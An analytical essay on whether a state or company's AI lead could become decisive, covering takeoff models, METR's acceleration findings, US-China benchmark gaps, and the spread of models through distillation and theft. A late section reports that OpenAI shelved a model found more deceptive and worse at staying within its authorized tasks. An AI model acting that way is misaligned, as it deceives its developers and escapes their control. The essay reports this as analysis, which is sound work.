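New ciphers, spies and independent rediscovery wore down the codebreaking leads. An AI lead would face similar pressures, but it might also grow, because a state with better AI could use it to do AI research and find the next improvements sooner than its rivals.

### A lead of months

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a modest lead could become decisive even if AI improved gradually and many projects took part. He started from Paul Christiano's forecast that the coming change would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. The argument has three steps:

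1. At several points in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. Kokotajlo borrows chess ratings, in which a 400-point advantage means winning about 90 percent of the time, and guesses that Germany in 1939 had roughly that advantage over the entire world of 1910.
2. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years is worth as much as those 30 years.
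3. Leads of that size are fairly common, and an AI project could keep one by hoarding its discoveries.

He put the chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world at 30 percent or more.

During the Industrial Revolution, Britain passed laws to keep its new technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo replied that a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project, and that the project would have to keep its secrets for only a few years. He also expected spying to speed up much less than research, since the people and institutions involved in spying would stay much the same. Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

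### Ideas and time

In a later post, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he withdrew the third step because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compared the rivals to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind.

The same thing happens when both rivals follow one exponential path. At a continuous growth rate of 0.5 a year, capability multiplies by 1.65 every year, and a six-month lead makes the leader 1.28 times as capable as the follower. At a rate of 5 a year, capability multiplies by 148 every year, and the same six-month lead makes the leader 12 times as capable.

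This helps the case for a decisive lead, but it assumes that each rival makes all its progress alone. If most progress is public, a speed-up shrinks the leader's lead in time. Suppose that a field produces 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 private ones, a three-year lead. If the field speeds up tenfold, a follower can gain 300 ideas in 0.3 years, so the lead falls to less than four months even though the leader has lost none of its ideas. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* concludes that keeping a three-year lead through such a speed-up would be almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year one in the twentieth century.

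How hard it would be to restore a lead depends on how much of its progress the leader can keep private. Suppose that the leader in this example now gains 1,000 ideas a year and the follower learns only the public ones. The leader would need 24 years to restore its three-year lead if a tenth of its new ideas were private, and about two and a half years if half were. These estimates are optimistic for the leader, because they leave out anything the follower discovers for itself.

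Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive lead. He also quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major power, unlike a company, could plausibly pull ahead and easily win a war, and that it would need less time to do so if progress accelerated. A country with several leading AI companies might hold a larger private share of the research than any one of them, but only if the companies shared what they knew with each other and nobody else.

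A commenter on the review asked whether military superiority would depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "maybe". The answer probably depends on what the leader wants to do. A single operation depends on how much more the leader can do than its rivals on that day. But if the leader first needs two years to build factories, a follower four months behind will reach the capability the leader started with long before the factories are finished.

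### RAND's model of two economies

Kokotajlo's model contains nothing but ideas. The RAND study mentioned earlier, by Sytsma, adds the economies around them. It follows four gaps between a leading and a following bloc:

- technology, meaning how productive each unit of human or AI work is;
- deployment, meaning how much AI labour the economy uses;
- hardware, meaning the chips, data centres and power available to run AI;
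- capital, meaning all other machines and buildings.

All the gaps are in natural logarithms, so zero means parity and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. The income gap is 0.3 times the capital gap plus 0.7 times the sum of the technology and deployment gaps.

The leader gets a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which outside advantages widen the gaps between it and its rivals. After these advantages fade, feedback loops can keep widening the gaps. Better technology makes it worthwhile to deploy more AI, and experience from deployment improves the technology. Higher income pays for more hardware, which allows more deployment. Meanwhile, imitation and saturated markets tend to close the gaps.

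In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful. If *x* is the technology gap and *z* the deployment gap, then

rate of change of *x* = *λₓx* + *βz*

rate of change of *z* = *ρx* + *λ_z z*

Here *β* is how strongly deployment improves technology, and *ρ* is how strongly technology encourages deployment. Each *λ* is the rate at which a gap changes by itself. A *λ* of −0.14, for example, would halve a gap every five years if nothing else affected it. Both gaps shrink to nothing if

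*λₓ* + *λ_z* < 0 and *λₓλ_z* > *βρ*.

Suppose that *λₓ* is −0.14 and *λ_z* is −0.20, so their product is 0.028. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is below 0.028, and the follower catches up. If both are 0.2, their product is 0.04, which is above 0.028, and even a small lead grows. This can happen without the leader's AI improving itself.

If *λₓ* is positive, the technology gap grows faster as it widens, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion. The deployment gap always decays in this model, so *λₓλ_z* is then negative, the second condition fails, and the blocs must diverge. Because the gap is a logarithm, doubling it squares the leader's advantage. At a *λₓ* of 0.25, the gap doubles about every 2.8 years if nothing else changes. Over three doublings, a technology lead of 1.5 times becomes 2.25 times, then about 5, then about 26.

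Scarce hardware slows the leader but may not stop its lead from growing, because a richer leader can buy more chips. The blocs diverge when *βμ* > *λₓ*(*λ_h* + *μ*), where *μ* is how strongly income feeds hardware investment and *λ_h* is the rate at which the hardware gap changes by itself. Slow investment in other capital mostly delays the divergence.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about 21 percent, the leader and follower tended back towards parity. In another 28 percent, they diverged so slowly that the leader's income was on average only about 30 percent higher than the follower's at the end. In the remaining 51 percent, the leader became at least a hundred times as rich as the follower.

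| Driver | Runs with a hundredfold gap | Share of those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing technology | 1,942 | 96% |
| Income reinvested in hardware | 80 | 4% |
| Deployment improving technology | 2 | 0.1% |

Lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months had less effect than one might expect, raising the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from about 42 to 60 percent. According to Sytsma's summary, the median time for the gap to appear was about 14.5 years without self-reinforcing technology and about 10 years with it, though a few runs with it took only three. The model therefore supports the idea that a lead can compound, but not that a lead of a few months would usually become decisive quickly.

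### What the simulations assume

The 51 percent depends heavily on the range chosen for *λₓ* and is not a forecast. Sytsma drew *λₓ* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62 percent of the runs, or roughly 2,500, assumed that a technology lead reinforces itself. Around 78 percent of those runs produced a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent (82 runs) of the other 1,500 or so. A reader who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI leads reinforce themselves would therefore expect a hundredfold gap in about 13 percent of cases.

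The top of the range comes from a rough calculation. AI software has recently improved by about 1.4 log units a year. Sytsma assumes that automated research would quadruple this rate, adding 4.2 a year. Sytsma then counts half of that addition as relevant to the wider economy's technology, and a quarter of that half as lasting after rivals have imitated what they can, which leaves about 0.5.

This calculation has two problems. It gives a constant speed advantage, but the model multiplies that number by the size of the gap, so the advantage grows as the leader pulls away. With a hundredfold technology gap, the leader would gain 2.3 a year instead of 0.5. This seems to be either a mistake or a strong extra assumption. The calculation also assumes that only the leader has automated its research. If the follower did the same a year later, an advantage of 0.5 a year would have improved the leader's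 relative position by a factor of about 1.65 by then. After that, the gap would keep growing only if the leader's newer AI researchers were sufficiently better than the follower's.

Sytsma also assumes that AGI can replace people in every kind of work. In an appendix, he lets AI replace people only imperfectly and finds that a decisive advantage is still possible, with different timing. But in the cases he covers there, enough AI can eventually make up for a lack of people. If a tenth of the work on some product had to be done by people at their usual speed, unlimited AI could make production at most ten times as fast, and a hundredfold gap would be much harder to reach.

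The model also has constant rates of imitation and only two blocs, with no allies or neutral countries. In reality, a follower might catch up faster the further behind it was, because it would have more to copy. Sytsma notes that the gap could then grow very large but stay finite, rather than widen forever.

Finally, the model assumes that AGI does what its operators intend. This assumption matters a lot because nearly all the extreme outcomes come from the loop in which AI improves AI, where people would find it hardest to supervise the work. A cautious leader would check each generation of AI researchers before letting it design the next, which would weaken the loop.

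### Acting early or acting hard

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The stronger of two policies, "full-stack denial", slowed the leader's research and restricted its chip supply and ability to build infrastructure. The table shows how often it prevented a hundredfold gap.

| Strength of denial | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
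| Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Strong | 12% | 93% |

The other policy limited the leader's sales to third countries. It prevented the gap in less than 1 percent of the self-reinforcing runs and at most 19 percent of the other runs.

Acting earlier helped against self-reinforcing technology. Strong denial then worked about a quarter of the time, but this advantage disappeared quickly as the gap widened. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than intensity, which seems too sweeping. Without self-reinforcement, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, and the difference between weak and strong action was enormous. (These percentages come from only about 80 runs.)

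A follower with a fifth of the leader's income could restrict the leader's supplies only if it or its allies controlled something the leader needed. It would also have to recognize the danger early, and the history of Enigma suggests that even governments with good evidence can take years to do that.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

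Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's combined benchmark score had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

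*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of it. Four-fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. METR thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives an example of such a factor. It found acceleration on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of a better method, which was to train "reasoning models" to work through a problem before answering. Rivals such as DeepSeek soon had reasoning models too.

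The public cannot check most of the case for AI-driven acceleration. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. If the company is right, some of what it has learned about automating research is an advantage that depends on secrecy.

Forecasters took the result seriously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have its automated researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no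 AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50 percent chance of this happening before 2029.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic had said in a securities filing that week that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thought METR's findings showed that it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also called it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed an early warning threshold.

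In September 2026 OpenAI described how AI was speeding up the company's research. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and mandatory safety rules.

### Who gets the speed-up?

Acceleration by itself does not make a lead grow. If a leader doubles its speed while a follower continues at the old pace, the leader gains another year's worth of the follower's progress every year. If both double their speed, a lead that consists of a fixed stock of private ideas lasts half as long. On the evidence so far, at least two competing companies are speeding up at once. They also sell many of the tools involved, so outsiders can use those tools for research too.

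The companies do have some advantage over their customers, because a developer can use its newest model for research while everyone else is still using the previous one. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump, and that the acceleration became clear once METR included unreleased models.

The leader can also use much more AI. If each researcher used $2,000 worth a day, the bill over 250 working days would be $500,000 per researcher a year. A rich state could pay this if it had access to the models and enough chips to run them, but a state short of chips could not fully catch up just by learning the leader's methods.

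### Harder problems and scarce computers

AI research may also become harder as the easiest ideas run out. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that, for this reason, METR's estimate understates how much AI is helping. AI speeds up the research work but does not directly add chips or data, so the work must become far more than twice as fast for progress to double. This supports the view that AI is already powerful, but it also gives reason to doubt that each further gain will lead to another of the same size.

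Whether the loop accelerates or fades depends on whether research speed grows faster than the work needed for each advance. Suppose that AI does all the research and that doubling its capability doubles its research speed. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, it takes 0.75 times as long (1.5/2), but if each takes three times as much work, it takes 1.5 times as long. In the next table, the first doubling takes 12 months, and a follower on the same path starts six months later and copies nothing.

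| Months since the leader began | Leader's advantage if each doubling takes 1.5 times the work | Leader's advantage if each doubling takes 3 times the work |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 36 | 2.7 times | 1.2 times |
| 45 | 14 times | 1.2 times |

The follower is six months behind throughout. In the middle column, that delay matters more and more, and the formula gives infinite capability after 48 months. Some limit would stop the process before then, and the follower would reach the same limit six months later unless the leader had prevented it. In the right-hand column, the leader's advantage slowly fades even though nobody steals or copies anything.

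Nobody outside the companies knows which column is closer to the truth. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis. Lorica describes the same finding as applying to the next year, which is too short a period to show whether a loop would run for ten years. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

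The parts of a project that AI does not speed up also limit the overall gain. Kwa, a METR researcher, has modelled this limit for faster coding, though this is a personal opinion and some colleagues disagree with it. If coding and other work each take half of a project's time, and neither can replace the other, even instant coding would only double the project's speed. Coding 10 times as fast would make the project about 1.8 times as fast.

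This limit should loosen as AI takes over more of the remaining tasks. A shortage of computing power is harder to overcome, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips for experiments and 1,000 researchers, so each can use 100 chips. If it added 99,000 automated researchers, each researcher would have one. They may choose better experiments and waste less, but they cannot all train large models at once. If chips limit progress, the leader's advantage will depend less on how clever its AI is and more on each side's access to chips, which a rival cannot gain through reasoning alone.

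### Do organizations set the pace?

The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that organizations set the pace at which AI changes the world. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The paper separates advances in AI methods from the much slower process of turning them into products and getting people and organizations to adopt them. They also argued that benchmarks are a poor guide to how useful AI is in real work.

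The warning about benchmarks applies to METR's result, which covers well-specified tasks. Automated researchers can most easily improve on benchmarks with clear answers, because they can tell at once whether a change has worked. Progress in planning a campaign or running a ministry might be much slower, so a leader could have a large advantage on benchmarks but only a small one in government.

In Sytsma's terms, slow organizations mean a low *ρ*, because better technology does not quickly lead to more deployment. In the earlier example, the lead grew when *β* and *ρ* were both 0.2. If *ρ* were 0.05 instead, the product of *β* and *ρ* would be 0.01, well below the 0.028 needed for the lead to grow, and the follower would catch up. A follower whose offices, factories and armed forces adopted AI faster could even have the larger economy for a time, despite using slightly older models.

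The argument is weaker against self-reinforcing technology. Hospitals and armies need years to change their procedures, but an AI company can start using a new model for research on the day it finishes training. It has only a few thousand employees, most of them eager to use the model, and it does not need anyone else to reorganize. Slow organizations could therefore keep the leader's economy from pulling ahead for years, while its best AI systems, still mostly inside a few companies, kept extending their lead.

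## How large are AI leads today, and how fast do they close?

As of December 2026, American companies make the best AI models. Estimates published since May put the best Chinese models a few weeks to nine months behind. The estimates differ partly because the gap changed during the year and partly because testers measure it differently.

Testers also differ in which groups they compare. Some compare American models with Chinese ones, while others compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners, with open-weight ones. The two gaps are similar because most leading Chinese models are open-weight. The groups don't match exactly, though, since Amazon's Ergo is American and open-weight, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is Chinese and closed.

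### From Kimi K3 to MiniMax-M4

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released a model called Kimi K3. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that it ranked third that month on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks for the first time. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

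By mid-September Kimi K3 had dropped to ninth, behind newer models from four American companies. Moonshot's stronger version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was released on 23 October and entered the index in fourth place. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all top ten places on 8 December. The best Chinese model was now MiniMax-M4, from another company, in twelfth place with 47 points, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65. In January the best Chinese model had trailed by only 4 points, although the index has since changed.

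Judging the race in July or in December alone would have given a very different answer. Companies release major models every few months, so the gap narrows suddenly when a follower releases one and widens when the leader does.

### Counting the months

A gap in months is hard to measure because the follower's score usually falls between the scores of two earlier leading models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways to handle this. Suppose the leading model scored 50 in January, a new one scored 60 in July, and a follower scores 55 in September. The follower is eight months behind the January model. It is two months behind the July model, but this understates the gap because the follower has not yet matched that model's score. A smooth line through the leaders' scores, the method scaling01 prefers, reaches 55 in April, which makes the gap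 five months.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the leading models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. It compared them on an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. This test was lenient, because Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted the open-weight model as level if it won in at least 5 percent of those recalculations. When Epoch required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

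A rough calculation supports the longer figure. The two groups differed by 8 points on average, and Epoch AI has found that the leading score rises by about 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a slightly larger gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, putting the model about eight months behind. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. The best American model scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's scored 800, so the American model had about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek's model solved half the time, the American one would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

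The most recent count is shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had set. Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days and Ergo took 177. Such a count stops when the follower reaches the old score, so it does not change if the leader releases a much better model the next week.

### Points, percentages and votes

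The same model can look nearly level with the leader or far behind it, depending on the test. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index on 27 October, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had been released four days earlier and had not changed. It scored 55 on the old version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and 46 on the new one.

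Among other changes, the new version dropped a test of office work on which Kimi K3.1 Pro had come third, almost level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It also added a test, with 15 percent of the weight, in which AI agents carry out scientific research tasks. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives Moonshot's own figures for an early version of that test, which are 38 percent for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 63 for Opus 5.5 and 68 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If the 25-point gap between Kimi and Opus were the same on the index's version, the test would account for almost 4 of the 12 points.

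Press reports often give the US-China gap as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites 2.7 percent from Stanford's AI Index, ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6 percent for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent in October. A lead that is small in percentage terms may still matter. If one model gets 97 percent of a test right and another gets 94, the gap is 3 points, but the second model makes twice as many mistakes.

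A model can lead in user votes and still trail far behind on a difficult test. On the website Arena, people compare two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that Kimi K3 ranked first for front-end code, which produces the part of a website that visitors see, with a rating of 1,679 to Claude Fable 5's 1,631. If the ratings work like chess ratings, Kimi K3 would win about 57 percent of comparisons between the two. But on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics, Kimi K3 scored about 39 percent, while some American models scored close to 90. Votes may miss this gap because few users ask for research-level proofs, while most can easily see which web page looks better.

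| Source | Comparison | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| The Decoder | Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, votes on front-end code | July 2026 | Kimi ahead by 48 points |
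| Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed model | October 2026 | 3 points on the old index, 12 on the new |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and earlier closed models | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Huxiu | MiniMax-M4 and Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 18 points |

The best Chinese models appear to trail by about half a year in general ability, by less in everyday coding, and by more in science, mathematics and hacking. Fedasiuk told Chow in July, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

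### Why the real lead may be larger

Public scores cover only released models, and Epoch warns that the leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best ones. Old tests also hide part of the lead, because they can't separate good models once all of them score above 90 percent. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark is a product of its era, so nobody should use a single set of benchmarks to compare models over several years.

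Developers can also tune a model to well-known benchmarks. Epoch finds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions the developers have not seen. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz thought the model was probably better on benchmarks than in practical use, and guessed that it was six months behind overall, and at least four.

CAISI's result could reflect bias in its choice of tests. A commenter in the online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* noticed that two of the tests with the largest gaps were private ones that CAISI ran itself. The commenter thought DeepSeek had tuned its model to public tests, but pointed out that a suspicious reader could say the US government had found American models best on tests that only it could run. That suspicion is reasonable for one evaluation, but it is less convincing now that Artificial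 Analysis, a private company, has also found a much larger gap after moving most of its index to private questions or answers.

The lead is particularly large in hacking. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested models on 41 real flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the best American models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

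### Why it may matter less than it looks

A follower doesn't need the best model if an older or weaker one can do the job. Cloutier and colleagues think Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that lifted Anthropic's annual revenue rate above $65 billion. Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day by August, twice the volume OpenAI had handled for outside developers at the end of March.

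The same UK and US tests included a simulated company network that an attacker had to take over in 32 steps. The strongest American model completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts, and Kimi K3 in 1 of 10. Even with this much weaker model, an attacker who had a 10 percent chance against each of ten similar, independent targets would have about a 65 percent chance of taking over at least one. The simulated network had no defenders and was built with a way in, so the estimate applies to careless companies, not to a well-guarded ministry.

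Chinese models' lower prices used to be another reason to give the American lead less weight. In July, Kimi K3 cost 40 percent less than a slightly weaker Anthropic model, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By December, much of this price advantage had gone. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 and cost $5.08. Customers can still download Chinese models and run them on their own computers, which matters to anyone who does not want to depend on an American company.

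### How capabilities spread

Published research is the oldest way that knowledge spreads between AI companies. Chinese companies now publish a lot of it, and *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* describes the design of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). American companies can learn from this research as easily as Chinese ones can, so publication does not always help the follower catch up.

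A follower can also learn from a product's existence. OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, on 12 September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. But customers could see that extra thinking time improved the answers, which suggested to rivals what to try. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, 130 days later, and R1 scores between o1-mini and the full o1 on Epoch's index. As with the simultaneous discoveries described earlier, it is hard to say how much of DeepSeek's progress came from imitation and how much it would have made anyway.

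When staff change jobs, contracts can stop them from taking documents but can do little to stop them from taking what they remember, such as which experiments failed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a finding that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had studied in China as undergraduates, and a survey in which a third of AI workers with one to five years' experience had changed jobs in the past year. These figures are only indirect evidence about the national lead, because many Chinese graduates stay in the United States, and a researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic narrows the gap between two American companies.

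Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is faster. The US government has accused Chinese developers of doing this on an "industrial scale". Mowshowitz called Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled", which suggests that copying explains only part of its quality.

A developer can distil only the outputs it can get from the leading model. American companies block many requests for attack code, so a rival that copies their models' answers will collect few good examples. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this might explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at hacking.

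Theft has no such limit. A model's weights are a file, so a thief who copied them would have the leader's current model at once. The thief would still need enough chips to run it and would not automatically know how to train the next one. Stolen notes about training methods would take longer to exploit but could help with several generations of models. Abiri's best example is a 2023 breach at OpenAI that exposed internal details of its AI development. He also mentions the theft of hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT passwords, which endangered customers but did not give anyone the model. Also in 2023, somebody leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA, and outsiders quickly built many other models on it.

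Developers now give away much stronger models on purpose. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, twelve days after announcing it, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the model needs 2.8 terabytes of memory. That is too much for a home computer, but a government or a medium-sized company could afford the machines. Nobody can take back a model that others have downloaded. Followers could share less in future if they grow more cautious. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately limited the new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

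### How falling costs help followers

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. Some costs have fallen much faster. In less than 18 months, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents, a factor of 750, or more than 80-fold a year.

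The cost of training a model seems to fall more slowly than these costs of using one. Abiri cites an estimate that matching GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, cost $4.6 million that year and $450,000 in 2022, a roughly threefold drop each year. So a poorer country may be able to afford to run a given level of AI long before it can afford to train it, and it can skip the training by using open-weight models.

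Falling costs help a follower much less if it wants to overtake the leader, because the leader can also spend the savings on a larger model or more automated researchers. The current lead may therefore not shrink, even though last year's lead loses value.

### Chips and data centres spread slowly

A Chinese company can copy a training method in months, but not a chip factory. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI compared Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. The Chinese site had about 7 percent of the American site's computing capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

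Other estimates suggest that the comparison between the two sites isn't misleading, even though two sites don't represent whole countries and a developer can spread its work over several smaller centres. In 2025, Abiri estimated that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China. Huxiu cites a calculation that one leading American laboratory has the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, more than 36 times as many as DeepSeek.

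The delay is surprisingly short for such a large difference in computing. Suppose that better methods make training four times as efficient each year, as Amodei guessed, and that a follower always has a fourteenth of the leader's computing. The follower could match the leader's present model once methods had become 14 times as efficient, which would take almost two years (4^1.9 is about 14). The measured lag is closer to six months. Copying probably accounts for much of this shorter lag. American companies also use many of their chips to serve customers, and Chinese companies have rented computing abroad.

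The computing gap shows up in the models. Mowshowitz judged Kimi K3 to be further behind in pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, than in post-training, which later teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Computing shortages may also be starting to delay releases. EconoTimes reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, may not appear until 2027, and that the gap between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to a year or more. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a lag of up to nine months as China runs short of chips and American companies crack down on distillation.

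Some evidence points the other way. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, points out that Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, and counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models. The best Chinese developer changed at least twice between June and December, from Z.ai to Moonshot to MiniMax, so a setback at one company need not hold back the country. But these dozens of companies also split a limited supply of chips.

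### Problems of control cost time

Safety problems have already slowed one leading company. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

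OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the public delay was perhaps a month or two. If the company was six months ahead of its Chinese rivals, that was between a sixth and a third of its lead. The American lead shrank less, because Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was at the top of the index that October. A government that put all its work into one project would have had no second developer to fall back on.

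After shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI still had what it had learned from building the model and could have gone on using it internally. But an unreleased model would do most to extend a lead by automating research, and a model that deceives its operators and exceeds its instructions is a risky choice for that work. A less careful follower could save time by skipping checks for such behavior, but it would then be less likely to have the controllable AI that the whole case for dominance depends on.

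### Abiri's critique of the durable lead

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues against what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the policy of giving up safety rules to win the AI race. He thinks the policy rests on three assumptions: that a burst of speed can produce a lasting lead, that regulation slows developers enough to matter, and that winning brings more security than danger. He calls the first the "durable lead assumption" and considers it false.

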